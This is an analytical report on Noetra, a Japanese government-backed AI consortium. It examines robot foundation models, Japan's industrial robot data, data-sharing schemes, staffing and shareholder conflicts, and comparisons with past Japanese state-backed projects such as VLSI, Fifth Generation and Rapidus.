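Sorting parts belongs in the first row, and much of assembly belongs in the last. The comparison with the charger experiment involves different robots and plugs, but the gap is large. A general model with no robot training failed every time, while a small model with extensive robot training succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts. These results suggest that general knowledge is nearly enough to decide where a part should go, but not to fit it into a tight hole.

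Astra was also far too slow. On a humanoid robot, one attempt at picking up and dropping an object took more than an hour, and the model spent about 90% of each run computing its next command. In a simulated kitchen where time kept running, it correctly chose to turn off the burner under a cooked egg, but the egg was charred by the time it did so. Faster chips will reduce these delays, and a student model could avoid most of them.

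The robots' hardware, not the model's knowledge, caused some failures. One robot's finger joints stalled under load and heated to 62°C, which ended the attempt. Another robot's torso overheated and stopped both of its attempts to collect flowers. A one-armed robot failed to put a flower in a vase because its wrist camera had no view of the opening. A two-armed robot succeeded after Astra moved the free arm's camera to a better position. A larger model may find workarounds like this one, but it can't cool a motor or give a robot a sense of touch.

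*VICTR* reached a similar conclusion from a small trial on a two-armed robot. Astra was already a capable planner, but models trained for that robot were still better at carrying out the physical tasks.

These experiments support using a large general model as a planner and a teacher, provided that it is among the best. They give less support to the goal of reaching a trillion parameters. Astra's results come from a model that OpenAI trained with far more computing power and experience than Noetra has, and nobody has shown that a weaker model of the same size would help a robot as much.

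### Where the technology stands in late 2026

Scores on simulated tests have risen very quickly. Before July 2026, the best specialised model completed about 9% of attempts on RoboDojo's full set of tasks. Xiaomi's model reached 14% that month. In October, the Joint Research Team reached 49% by combining Astra with π0.5 and with notes Astra had made from demonstrations. Astra reached 82% when given ten times the usual number of steps. A factory robot can seldom take that long, since every failed attempt may damage a part and hold up the line.

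Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has released two generations of robot models in four months. Gemini Robotics 2, announced in July, controls a humanoid "from feet to fingertips" (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). Its dexterity still lagged (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids*). Google focused on dexterity and reliability in the next version, Gemini Robotics 2.5, introduced on 10 November (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*). Google also designed it to learn new tasks faster, according to InfoQ's *DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 Aims to Make Robots Safer, More Dexterous* (2026).

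Physical Intelligence opened its newest models to outside developers in October. A customer uploads recordings from its own robots, Physical Intelligence trains a version on them, and the customer tests it and records more examples of whatever went wrong. One customer's driverless wheel loader now fills dump trucks on a commercial job in Utah. Another spent four days repeating this process to teach its two-armed robot to smooth the edges of spacers. Some customers are in Japan.

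These are real uses, but the business is young. At the end of October, Dina (2026) reported in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* that investors were discussing a valuation of about $20 billion for Physical Intelligence, which had no revenue.

Most robot models are still small. Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 uses a 2-billion-parameter model from the Cosmos family to process images and instructions. *Startup Releases 50-Billion-Parameter Physical General Foundation Model For Instant Robot Intelligence* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a larger model, but it is a twentieth the size of Noetra's reported target. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are also moving into physical AI, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by AIAIAI.FYI.

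SoftBank, NEC and Sony, three of Noetra's four founders, also intend to join Nvidia's Cosmos Coalition, which will help build open models for physical AI, according to Evertiq's *Nvidia partners with Japan firms to advance physical AI* (2026). If the coalition produces a good open world model before fiscal 2030, Noetra's third step will have to improve on a model that its own shareholders helped to make.

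## Whether Japan's factory data is an advantage

Japanese manufacturers probably have unusual records of how to make things well, but most of those records can't be used to train a robot to move. A robot controller learns from recordings that pair what the robot sensed with what it did. Japanese companies have to make most of these recordings from scratch, like their competitors in China and the United States.

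Supporters often group all of this together as "field data". In a video message at Noetra's launch, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi stressed the data that Japanese manufacturers had built up over many years, according to 吳. The AI Robot Association (AIRoA), however, wrote in its project plan that Japan has the technology for industrial robots but lacks the data that AI robots need. AIRoA is a Tokyo non-profit founded in 2025 to collect robot data for shared use.

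### What each kind of record can teach

A record that lacks either the movements or the matching images cannot train a controller by imitation, however much of it a company has. Most industrial records lack at least one of the two:

| Record | What it can train as it stands | What a robot controller would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Machine logs (current, temperature, tool position) | Fault warnings, quality prediction, machine settings | Camera images and arm movements |
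| Inspection images | A model that finds defects | Any movement at all |
| Maintenance records and fault reports | A language model that suggests causes and repairs | Images and movements |
| Recordings of skilled workers | A world model, or a controller's early training | The robot's own joint positions and forces |
| Robot movements with camera images | A controller | Little, if the new robot and job are similar |

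Machine logs are the largest of these stocks. According to NEDO's summary of one of its data projects, the machine-tool maker DMG Mori plans to collect more than 100 terabytes from about 1,000 machines at about 100 companies, with up to 1,000 readings a second. It plans to use the data first to detect faults, then to predict quality and choose better cutting conditions, and finally to extend the work to physical AI. These logs could train a model to act in a narrow sense, by adjusting the machine tool's speed, but not to pick up a part and load it into the machine.

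The construction-equipment maker Komatsu is collecting logs from more than 600 machines in at least ten factories, along with production plans and managers' reasons for changing them. This data could teach an AI to schedule a factory's work, which is useful for a planner but not for a controller.

Older industrial robots also leave records of their movements, but 100,000 repetitions of one programmed movement by a welding robot amount to roughly one demonstration for training a model, usually without camera images.

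Recordings of workers are closer to the data needed to control a robot. STATION Ai, a centre for start-ups, is equipping factory workers with head and wrist cameras and tracking 21 points on each hand. It will also record robots doing matching jobs, so that a model can learn how hand movements correspond to robot movements. Old training videos don't include these measurements. Software can estimate hand positions from the videos, but it can't reliably estimate how hard a worker pressed.

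The missing recordings would be expensive to collect. At a September panel on the subject, reported in *フィジカルAIのカギを握る学習データをどう集めるのか？* (柳谷, 2026), AIRoA's technical head, Tatsuya Matsushima, suggested that a general robot model might need several hundred thousand hours of real robot data, about ten times as much from handheld grippers, and even more video from a person's viewpoint. He added that nobody knows the right numbers yet.

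Synthetic data can fill part of the gap. Noetra's head of model development, Daisuke Okanohara, told the panel that developers can already make convincing variations of real images and video, but touch and unfamiliar physical effects still require real recordings. Matsushima said that buying an item from IKEA can be quicker than modelling it in 3D. If simulation improves, visual data will become less of an advantage, though touch data may keep its value longer.

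### Robot numbers in Japan and China

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) published its latest yearly count on 24 September 2026. The installation figures below come from IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, and the stock figures from IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026), which uses the previous year's report:

| | Japan | China |
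|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots installed in 2025 | 36,219 | 354,000 |
| Change from 2024 | −19% | +20% |
| Share of world installations | about 6% | 59% |
| Robots in use, previous report | roughly 450,000 | about 2 million |

China installed nearly ten robots for every one in Japan, up from between six and seven the year before. Japan also fell behind the United States to third place, and IFR does not expect a major recovery soon.

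Japan is stronger as a maker of robots. IFR's September release doesn't give each country's share of production, but in their own data project, FANUC, Yaskawa and Kawasaki Heavy Industries put their combined share at about 25% of the world market and 70% of Japan's. Chinese makers installed 195,000 robots in China in 2025, about a third of all installations worldwide, excluding their exports. The two shares may not use the same measure, but they make it hard to argue that Japanese makers have access to more robots than Chinese makers do.

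Chinese factories are also automating the industries in which Japan claims special know-how. According to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), electronics factories installed 96,400 robots, carmakers 78,900, and metal and machinery companies 78,700, a rise of 44% for the last group. Foreign suppliers provided about 159,000 of China's new robots. Japanese makers presumably sold some of these, but the sales don't give them a right to the customers' data.

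An installed robot produces no useful training data unless someone adds cameras, varies the work and saves the results. If 1% of the robots installed in 2025 each recorded 2,000 useful hours in a year, China would have about 7 million hours, roughly ten times Japan's 720,000. Japan's total would still be several times larger than any robot dataset mentioned so far, so at present Japan is limited less by its number of robots than by how few of them record anything useful.

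Some Chinese companies also publish recordings. AGIBOT, a Chinese robot maker, has released AGIBOT WORLD 2026, a dataset of real-world robot work that developers elsewhere can use. Xiaomi's 100,000 hours of handheld-gripper recordings also suggest that Chinese developers are collecting data without relying on factory archives.

### What Japan has recorded so far

AIRoA has the largest Japanese collection of robot data, with 80,000 hours by mid-2026. Only 18,000 of those hours had been cleaned to remove unusable recordings. AIRoA's first target was 100,000 hours from at least 35 standard robots. By January 2026 it was aiming for a million hours from hundreds of humanoids, according to its job advertisement *R&D-004 Intern Research Scientist (Robotics)* (2026).

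Even a million hours would be small next to the "100,000-year data gap" (nearly 900 million hours) that Yukiyasu Domae, who leads a robotics team at AIST, cited in a March 2026 talk. He was comparing robot recordings with the text and images on the internet. The comparison may be too pessimistic, because robot models start from models already trained on pictures and words, and so might need less data than language models do.

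AIRoA has also published a smaller dataset that pairs camera images with joint positions and the forces at the robot's wrist. According to *AIRoA MoMa Dataset*, the recordings include labelled failures, which existing datasets lacked. Failures are useful because a factory robot has to notice when a grip has gone wrong.

Much of the data recorded in Japan is of simple jobs. Domae (2025) listed 20 tasks from AIST's mock shop, where a robot picked up instant noodles 235 times and chewing gum 198 times. The tasks add up to about 3,200 attempts. In another AIST experiment, 1,100 attempts lasted about six hours, so the shop recordings may total only about 18 hours.

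NEDO's newer data projects are larger. These are the planned amounts of usable data, in hours:

| Project | Robot recordings | Recordings of people | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRoA | 13,000 | – | Housework, in homes and mock homes |
| Kawasaki, Yaskawa, FANUC and partners | 5,000 | – | Sorting parts into kits, soft objects, plugging in connectors |
| STATION Ai | 2,000 | 8,000 | Ten kinds of factory task |
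| ELEMENTS, a Tokyo technology company | – | 1,500 | Skilled manufacturing, with spoken explanations |
| Bears, a housekeeping company | – | 10,125 | Cleaning and other work in customers' homes |

The projects would produce about 20,000 hours of robot recordings, but only about 7,000 of those hours involve factory work. That is far below Matsushima's estimate of what a general model needs, although it could be enough to adapt an existing model to particular jobs.

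The three robot makers' project probably has the best chance of providing a real advantage. The companies are recording touch, including contact force and slipping, along with images and movements. Touch is hard to simulate, and it matters for plugging in connectors and fitting parts into tight holes, which current models do badly. It is also hard to record. The partners expect to keep only 5,000 of 18,000 raw hours, or about 30%, compared with about 40% for ordinary robot recordings.

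Another group of projects started in October 2026. In NEDO's *製造・物流現場の省人化を目的とする、国産双腕二足ヒューマノイド・VLAモデルの研究開発*, a start-up called Atom plans to collect 150,000 hours of data from 200 humanoids by September 2029. The home builder MW plans to collect the same number of hours of housework data by then. SoftBank's language-model subsidiary, SB Intuitions, plans to collect 10,000 hours of data on packing, wiring and similar factory work. If these projects succeed, Japan will have a large amount of robot data by the end of the decade, but it will be newly collected rather than data its factories already had.

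AIRoA argues that foreign data cannot replace recordings of tatami mats, sliding doors and futons. This is a good reason to record Japanese homes, but those recordings would mostly help robots sold in Japan. For exports, Japan needs data that also improves robots in German or Thai factories.

### Why companies hold data back

A detailed machine log can reveal a trade secret. The path of a cutting tool shows the shape of the part, and the speeds and temperatures show how the company made it. A competitor with the log for an aircraft engine part could learn methods that took the company years to work out.

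The shareholders also compete. FANUC, Yaskawa and Kawasaki sell robots to the same factories, and DMG Mori, Okuma and Yamazaki Mazak sell machine tools to the same workshops. If Okuma contributed its best records of cutting a difficult alloy, a shared model would help DMG Mori's customers as much as Okuma's. Each company therefore does best if the others contribute and it does not. DMG Mori and its partners told NEDO that the market would not lead competitors to combine their data, and used this to argue for public money and a neutral host.

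The three robot makers have nevertheless agreed to record data together. It probably helps that they are recording new data and don't have to hand over their archives. Okuma and Yamazaki Mazak are not among the named members of DMG Mori's project, which runs on DMG Mori's data platform.

Incompatible formats also make factory data expensive to use. ELEMENTS describes sensor logs, design files and inspection records as scattered within companies and not standardised. Two robots with different joints also need different commands for the same movement. AIST, with AIRoA and Toyota, has released a common interface for recording robot data, and AIRoA publishes in a format that the main robot models can read. In May 2026, METI chose nine projects to prepare industrial data for AI (*Selection of Nine R&D Themes related to Making Manufacturing and Other Data*, 2026). This suggests that much of the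 existing data is not yet usable.

Some of the data no longer exists. At the September panel, METI official Toshikazu Okuya asked companies to stop discarding data to save on storage before they knew its value.

A robot maker may also have no right to the data from its robots. The factory that bought the robot controls access to the site, and the part the robot handles may belong to the factory's customer. In STATION Ai's project, a manufacturer owns the raw recordings from its factory and helps set the terms for sharing the processed version. *Data Act and Physical AI*, by the law firm CMS, describes the EU's Data Act as the first coherent set of EU rules on data from connected products. Under the Act, the user of a connected robot has a right to the data it generates, and the maker generally needs a contract with the user before using non-personal data itself. A Japanese maker would therefore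 generally need its European customers' agreement to train on data from their robots.

### Ways to use the data without giving it away

In **private training**, each company trains its own copy of a model on its own servers, so the data doesn't improve the shared model. Every company also needs its own engineers and computers, and has to repeat the work when a better base model comes out.

Companies can pool data by giving selected recordings to a neutral body such as AIRoA or AIST, which cleans them, removes names and other identifying details, and controls access. This improves one model for everyone, but companies withhold their most valuable records, and anonymisation can remove details that a model needs. ELEMENTS plans to gather 50,000 business documents and 1,500 hours of recordings but expects to keep only about 12,000 items after screening out confidential material.

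**Federated training.** The model travels to the data. Each company trains a copy on its own records and sends back only the new parameters, and a central server averages them:

w = Σ (n_k / n) × w_k

Here w_k is a parameter's value after training at company k, n_k is the amount of data that company used, and n is the total. If three companies with 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 hours of data train the parameter to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the new value is 0.35. The companies then start the next round of training from that value.

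If the model has a trillion parameters at 16 bits each, every company would have to send 2 terabytes per round and own enough chips to train the whole model. Developers could avoid most of this by freezing the large model and training only a small added part, but the shared model would then learn less from the companies' data. Nobody at the centre can check the raw data for errors, and an attacker can sometimes recover pieces of it from the parameters. KDDI led a state-funded project on this kind of training from fiscal 2023 to 2025 and developed a model with about 150 million parameters, compared with the trillion reported for Noetra's.

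Companies seem to be moving towards pooling some data and training privately on the rest. Okuya said a shipbuilder would never release its data on welding a submarine, but might share ordinary welding movements for a common model and then add its special techniques privately. He said companies had become noticeably more willing to discuss such arrangements in a little under two years. Telexistence, a Tokyo company that makes robots for shops, takes a similar position. Its co-founder Sano told the panel that the company would share basic movements such as gripping and carrying but keep whatever makes its business strong.

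This compromise weakens the case for Noetra building its own model. Companies will share the movements that a Chinese competitor can most easily record for itself, and keep the knowledge that others can't match. They could add that knowledge to a foreign open-weight model just as well as to Noetra's. The case is stronger where companies share data that is hard to record, as the three robot makers are doing with touch.

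### Noetra's rules on investors' data

As of early December 2026, Noetra does not appear to have published any rules on its investors' data. The launch statement carried by Honda contains no commitment by shareholders to supply data, and no terms on who could see the data, whether a company could withdraw it, or whether Noetra could use it to train a model that the company's competitors would use. IDC (2026) describes the 44 investors as bringing their field data to the project, but no public document requires them to.

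The clearest obligations to share data come from NEDO's separate data projects. AIRoA and Bears must supply their datasets to Noetra's programme, STATION Ai guarantees access to its processed data, and the three robot makers list the programme's developers among the recipients of their data. Noetra can therefore count on some state-funded data, whatever its shareholders decide about sharing their own.

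The analyst firm theCUBE Research says the whole project depends on pooling the shareholders' data without exposing their trade secrets. That is probably too strong, since Noetra can build its language model and much of its multimodal model without this data. But Noetra does need to pool the data if it wants an advantage that other developers cannot get by buying or recording data themselves.

### What would show an advantage

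A good score for Noetra's model would not prove that Japanese data had helped, because the score could come from better engineering or more computing power. NEDO could ask for a more direct comparison at one of its yearly stage gates. Noetra would train one version with, say, 5,000 hours of the robot makers' touch recordings, another with 5,000 hours of the best foreign data, and a third with neither. All three would attempt the same jobs in factories that had supplied none of the data, including some outside Japan.

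The result would be most useful if stated as the hours of new recordings needed at each factory. For example, the third version might need 200 hours to reach 90% success. If the foreign data reduced that to 100 hours and the Japanese data reduced it to 40, the Japanese data would save each new customer 60 hours compared with the foreign data. If both reduced it to 100, the Japanese data would be useful but would not give Japan an advantage. Part of this method will already be in use in one of NEDO's new projects, in which the construction-robot company XNOVA will measure how performance rises with up to 3,000 hours of recorded work.

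Companies' behaviour would also be evidence. The three robot makers plan to sell their touch data in separate packages for different uses. If manufacturers freely choose to buy those packages instead of using free foreign recordings or making their own, the data is probably worth something. It would be an even better sign if Noetra's shareholders began supplying difficult, unsubsidised data of their own, because they know best what it is worth and have the most to lose by sharing it.

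## Whether an alliance of 44 companies can build it

Noetra's 44 owners don't have to agree on how to train the model. METI sets the goals, a small technical team works towards them, and most shareholders probably own too little to interfere. It is less certain that the team is large and stable enough for five years of work. The owners have also invested very little money, and several sell their own models.

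### Engineers on loan

Most of Noetra's research staff are engineers on loan, according to the founders' release carried by Honda. In Japan, an employee on loan keeps a contract with the home company but works under the host company's orders for an agreed period, usually a few years, before going back. The companies split the cost, and often the home company pays the salary and the host refunds some or all of it.

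Japanese companies commonly lend employees to one another. One Japanese foundation has arranged more than 280,000 employee loans and permanent transfers between companies since it opened in 1987, according to a sponsored article, 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *産業雇用安定センター40周年、その先へ*.

At the July launch, Noetra's president, Tamba, said its purpose was to bring together Japan's scattered AI research and offer the world a "third option" besides American and Chinese AI, according to 台灣產經新聞網. Borrowing engineers was probably the only quick way for Noetra to get experienced people, because few engineers in Japan have trained a large model and most of them already have secure jobs. The companies that lend them benefit too, because their engineers return with experience of a larger project than most of these companies could pay for.

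The main drawback is turnover. If 100 engineers each stayed for two years, about 50 would leave every year, and hardly anyone who worked on the first language model in fiscal 2026 would still be there for the model of physical space in fiscal 2030. Written records can't fully replace the people who leave, since engineers often remember failed settings and half-finished ideas that nobody wrote down.

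The companies that lend engineers to Noetra also control those engineers' later careers and may want them back early. Preferred Networks, for example, now has to staff its work for Mitsubishi Heavy Industries. Noetra does not appear to have said how long the engineers will stay or whether their companies can recall them.

### The size and pay of the team

The only figure for Noetra's staff is the plan for about 100 AI engineers that Nikkei reported in April. The technical reports on three leading open-weight models name the people who worked on them, which allows a rough comparison:

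| Team | People | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| Noetra | about 100 | Planned AI engineers |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | about 200 | Everyone named, including data labellers and business staff |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | more than 100 | Everyone named |
| Llama 3 (2024) | more than 500 | Everyone named |

These lists probably overstate the size of the teams, since they can include people who helped for only a few weeks, so a hundred good engineers could be enough to pretrain a large language model. But Noetra also has to work on video, sound and physical space, supply synthetic data and help other companies use its models. AIST's researchers and their university partners will do some of this, though their main task is exploratory research.

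China's experience suggests that a country can build such a team largely from its own engineers. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston, 2025) found that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had studied and worked only in China. But DeepSeek employs its researchers directly and can keep a team together from one model to the next.

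In early 2025, DeepSeek advertised salaries of up to 1.54 million yuan a year for AI researchers, or roughly 37 million yen at November 2026 exchange rates. Meta, which developed Llama, reportedly offered a few researchers packages worth more than $100 million that year. Noetra has not published its pay. An engineer on loan would normally earn about what the home company pays and would probably have no Noetra shares that could gain value if the model succeeded.

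Little information about hiring has appeared since July. The part of Imaizumi's post that an OpenAI model wrote lists ABEJA, Toshiba and the Matsuo Institute among organisations that have announced they are investing or sending engineers. ABEJA is not one of the 42 named shareholders, so it may be lending people without owning shares. Noetra does not appear to have announced a headcount by early December 2026, and it is unclear whether the number has reached 100.

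Noetra's shareholders also need engineers for their own products. Sakana AI's job advertisement *Software Engineer (Finance)* requires business-level Japanese, and the interviews are in Japanese. That requirement suits work with Japanese customers but excludes most of the world's AI engineers. If Noetra has a similar rule, it will recruit from the same small group as its shareholders.

### Who sets the priorities

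Noetra is an ordinary stock company, so a majority of shareholder votes is normally enough to elect its directors, while a merger or a change to its articles needs two-thirds. If the four founders still have the stakes of more than 10% each that Jiji Press reported in April, the other 40 shareholders have less than 60% in total, or under 1.5% each on average. By law, a shareholder needs 3% to demand to see the company's accounting books, so a typical small shareholder would have to join with others to do so, unless a private agreement gives it more rights.

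The owners have little money at risk. Nikkei Asia reported on 21 November that the 44 companies had invested only about 1 billion yen ($6 million) in total, according to 孙墨 (2026), in *日本投资“AI国家队”成本激增*, an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times. That is an average of about 23 million yen each, less than a year's pay for DeepSeek's best-paid advertised job. The government has budgeted 387 times the shareholders' total for the first year alone. The companies lending engineers may also pay part of their salaries, but nobody has published how much.

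Nikkei Asia also reported that the expected cost over five years had risen from 1 trillion to 1.8 trillion yen, because memory chips had become much more expensive and the yen had weakened. The state pays for both the chips and the research, so taxpayers would bear the increase. The shareholders have little financial reason to object or to ask for a smaller project.

A shareholder with so little invested might not fight over the model's design, but access to the chips could cause more serious disputes. Kazuo Hiyane of the Mitsubishi Research Institute, whom 孙墨 also quotes, thinks that fewer than 30,000 chips are far from enough for a physical AI model with a trillion parameters. He counts work on video, synthetic data and simulations as part of the computing need, and he also wants some capacity for Japanese developers to adapt the model to their own needs.

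Pretraining a mixture-of-experts model would take only a small part of the planned centre, so Hiyane's objection mainly concerns everything besides pretraining. For example, a robot maker might want 2,000 chips for a month to adapt the model to its robot arms while Noetra's engineers want the same chips to test a new world model, and someone would have to refuse one of them. Daisuke Okanohara directs the joint research project and would presumably have much influence over such decisions, but no public document explains how Noetra will divide computing time between its own research and its shareholders' requests.

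In September, the Japanese business magazine FACTA predicted that the project would end in regret. The article's headline, *「44社出資」の利害調整* (2026), refers to the problem of reconciling the investors' interests. METI's goals and the yearly reviews reduce one part of that problem by limiting how far any shareholder can redirect the work, but they also let the owners blame the ministry if nobody wants the model.

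### Shareholders that sell their own models

At least five shareholders besides SoftBank sell language models or services built on them. A good model from Noetra could help each of these companies, but it could also take some of their customers:

| Shareholder | Its own models | Possible use of Noetra's model |
|---|---|---|
| NEC | cotomi | A larger base for specialised models |
| Fujitsu | Takane, developed with the Canadian company Cohere | A Japanese base for later versions |
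| Preferred Networks | PLaMo | A stronger teacher for small models |
| Rakuten | Rakuten AI 3.0, reportedly built on a DeepSeek model | A replacement for the Chinese base |
| Sakana AI | Namazu, adapted from an Nvidia model, and Sawara, planned | Another worker for its Fugu service |

None of the five has said it will stop developing its own models. In the founders' release, NEC's chief executive, Takayuki Morita, wrote about "developing unique Japanese models", in the plural, so he probably expects several to coexist. Fujitsu promoted its own sovereign AI in October, three months after Noetra's launch, in a sponsored article, 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *外部AIに、企業の“頭脳”を預けてよいか？* (2026).

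David Ha of Sakana AI said in September 2025, before his company took a stake, that a new company building a gigantic model had a "quite low" chance of success, "especially in Japan" (Forster, 2025, *Top Japan start-up Sakana AI touts nature-inspired tech*). The stake cost Sakana AI perhaps a few tens of millions of yen, and it connects the company to the country's largest AI project while letting it follow its own plans.

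These companies can cooperate if they share the cost of the large model. They earn money by adapting models to particular customers, and pretraining a very large one would be expensive for any of them. 快科技, citing Nikkei, reported that Noetra's member companies will build their own applications on its model. NEC and Fujitsu could then compete for the same hospital or factory with different products built on that model, much as phone makers compete with phones that run the same operating system.

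A good base model depends on the same skills that make the companies' own models good. An engineer from NEC who knows how to filter Japanese text might improve Noetra's model and, indirectly, Fujitsu's next product. After two years, the engineer would return to NEC knowing what had worked for Preferred Networks. Each company that lends engineers therefore has a reason to send people who will learn a lot and to keep back those who know its best methods.

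Preferred Networks has not done this. It lent the leader of its PLaMo team, and its chief executive runs the research, which is good evidence that it takes the project seriously. Its position among the shareholders is complicated because Toyota is one of its backers, as *Japan to buy Nvidia Rubin chips to build an AI for robots* (2026) mentions, while Toyota's competitor Honda is a founder of Noetra.

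Lee Branstetter and Mariko Sakakibara (2002), in *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, compared companies' patents before, during and after they took part in government-sponsored research consortia in Japan. Consortia were more productive when they concentrated on basic research and when members had more to learn from one another. They were somewhat less productive when members sold competing products, although the evidence for this was weaker.

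If the same holds for AI, Noetra has started with its hardest task. Its first product is a language model for AI agents, and at least half a dozen shareholders already sell something similar. Far fewer have a world model to protect, so they may share more freely when the work turns to the physical world. By then, though, some shareholders may be contributing to a different model. Evertiq reports that Fujitsu, Hitachi and the three big robot makers intend to join Nvidia's Cosmos Coalition, as do SoftBank, NEC and Sony.

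### SoftBank's several roles

SoftBank Group, Masayoshi Son's investment company, controls and owns about 40% of SoftBank Corp., the mobile operator that co-founded Noetra. Each company has its own stock market listing and outside shareholders.

SoftBank Corp. supplied Noetra's president and promised it computing infrastructure, but it also sells its own Sarashina models. Chen described the consortium as headed by SoftBank.

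SoftBank Group is one of OpenAI's largest investors. In February 2026, it announced that it would invest another $30 billion in three instalments, the last due in October. This would bring its total investment to $64.6 billion (about 10 trillion yen) and its stake to about 13%. The total would be more than five times the latest estimate of Noetra's entire cost. SoftBank and OpenAI are also partners in Stargate, a plan to build data centres for OpenAI.

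SoftBank and OpenAI sell AI to large companies in Japan through SB OAI Japan, a joint venture they launched in November 2025. OpenAI owns half of it, and SoftBank Group and SoftBank Corp. together own the other half. Its main product, Crystal intelligence, connects OpenAI's models to a company's own data and systems. In February 2025, SoftBank Group said its own companies would spend $3 billion a year on OpenAI's products. That would be about 480 billion yen at mid-2026 exchange rates, more than the government's first-year budget for Noetra's programme.

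Critics can make a strong case that these roles conflict:

- If a Japanese manufacturer chooses Noetra's model for its AI agents, SB OAI Japan may lose a customer, and SoftBank has much more money in OpenAI than in Noetra.
- If Noetra rents computers or a building from SoftBank, a president who came from SoftBank will be negotiating with SoftBank over public money.
- SoftBank Group agreed in October 2025 to buy the robot business of the Swiss company ABB for about $5.4 billion. ABB competes with FANUC, Yaskawa and Kawasaki, three shareholders whose factory data Noetra would like to have.

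SoftBank's defenders can answer that the two models serve different customers. A bank may be happy to use OpenAI for office work, while a defence supplier or a steelmaker may refuse to send its data to a foreign company. SoftBank Corp. can sell to both, and it earns money from its data centres whichever model they run. If it wanted to protect OpenAI from Japanese competition, it had little reason to train Sarashina or recruit 40 other companies for Noetra. Few other Japanese companies can match SoftBank's experience running large computing centres.

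This is a convincing answer to the suspicion that SoftBank wants Noetra to fail, but it is less convincing about prices. SoftBank could want a good Japanese model and still charge too much for computing, and its small stake in Noetra would not discourage it from doing so. The division between office and factory also doesn't apply to Noetra's first model, which is for language and AI agents.

The risk over prices is fairly easy to reduce. Noetra could invite competing bids to supply its computing, publish the prices it pays, and leave decisions about SoftBank to directors with no connection to that company. Confirming whether Tamba still has a post at SoftBank would also help. As of early December 2026, Noetra does not appear to have published rules on conflicts of interest of this kind.

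### Four earlier projects

People who doubt that a state-backed alliance can succeed usually point to Japan's record. Four cases are the most useful for comparison, and many of the companies in them are now Noetra's shareholders:

| Project | Aim | Public money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLSI project, 1976–1980 | Methods for making the next generations of memory chips | About 30 billion yen of roughly 70 billion | Japanese companies made most of the world's memory chips by the mid-1980s |
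| Fifth Generation Computer project, 1982–1992 | Computers that could reason and understand language | 54 billion yen, nearly the whole cost | Working machines that few people used |
| Japan Display, from 2012 | One strong maker of small screens | About 460 billion yen in shares and loans | Losses for 11 years in a row to March 2025; a state-backed fund lost about 155 billion yen |
| Rapidus, from 2022 | Mass production of advanced 2-nanometre chips | About 2.9 trillion yen planned by fiscal 2027 | Working test transistors in 2025; mass production planned for fiscal 2027 |

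**The VLSI project** (for "very large-scale integration", putting many transistors on one chip) is the supporters' best example. Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba competed in computers and chips, yet lent about 100 researchers to a joint laboratory. Its head, Yasuo Tarui, came from a state institute. He chose problems that all five companies had to solve, such as drawing finer patterns on silicon with electron beams, and left chip design to the companies.

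Noetra's plan resembles the VLSI project in that competitors lend engineers to develop a common base and then build their own products. But the political scientist Scott Callon, in *Divided Sun* (1995), questioned how much the VLSI companies cooperated, because they did most of the research in their own laboratories. The companies also paid more than half the cost and already had factories and customers for memory chips. The national telephone company ran its own chip programme in the same years, so it's hard to tell how much of Japan's later success came from the joint laboratory.

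**The Fifth Generation project** resembles Noetra most closely in its aim and who paid for it. It too had a central laboratory staffed largely by researchers on loan, about 100 of them at its largest. Seven of the eight companies that supplied researchers are now Noetra shareholders. Callon describes companies that doubted the research would lead to products and took part largely because METI's predecessor wanted them to.

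Noetra faces a different technical risk from the Fifth Generation project, which built special computers for programming based on formal logic, an approach most of the industry never adopted. Noetra will use the same chips and broadly the same training methods as its foreign competitors. If it fails, it is more likely to have produced an ordinary model too late than computers that few people use.

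**Japan Display** combined the small-screen businesses of Sony, Toshiba and Hitachi. A state-backed fund initially invested 200 billion yen for 70% of the shares. The company borrowed and invested heavily to make liquid-crystal screens for phones, and in some years Apple bought more than half of its output. Then Apple and other phone makers moved to OLED screens, which Japan Display could not yet mass-produce. The fund provided more money several times. Callon himself became the company's chairman in 2020 and left in 2025 without returning it to profit.

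Noetra is not taking over a failing business, so the comparison is weaker than critics sometimes suggest, but the repeated rescues are still relevant. Once the state was the main owner, closing the company would have meant admitting a large public loss, and each new payment made that loss larger. METI could face the same choice if Noetra's costs keep rising and its first models disappoint.

Rapidus is the closest comparison in funding and timing. SoftBank, NEC, Sony and MUFG Bank were among its eight founding shareholders, which together invested 7.3 billion yen, while the state paid for almost everything else. SoftBank, NEC and Sony each invested 1 billion yen, about as much as all 44 Noetra shareholders combined have reportedly invested in that company.

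Private companies put more money into Rapidus after it made its first working test transistors in July 2025. In February 2026 it announced about 168 billion yen from some 30 companies. Noetra's shareholders might also put in more after a good first model. But Rapidus has permanent engineers and a licence for technology from the American company IBM, whereas Noetra has borrowed staff and will have to develop most of its model itself. Rapidus has also yet to prove that it can make chips in large numbers at a price customers will pay, so it doesn't yet show whether state-backed alliances work.

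### Whether the results have a common cause

Rivalry between members doesn't explain these results, because the VLSI project did well with five competing members and Japan Display did badly under a single management. The number of engineers doesn't explain them either, since the joint laboratories of the VLSI and Fifth Generation projects were about the same size.

The companies' share of the cost fits the record of past projects better. Companies paid most of the cost of the VLSI project and almost none of the cost of the Fifth Generation. But their spending may be more a sign of success than a cause of it, because companies willingly pay for research they already expect to use. Making Noetra's shareholders contribute more would not by itself improve the model, though it would show which of them believe in it.

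A more convincing explanation is whether the members had a product that could use the result. The VLSI companies could use a better production method as soon as it worked. The Fifth Generation companies had no product that needed a logic computer. Japan Display had a product and a very large customer, but the customer's needs changed faster than the company could adapt its factories. Four projects are too few to prove this, and they come from different industries.

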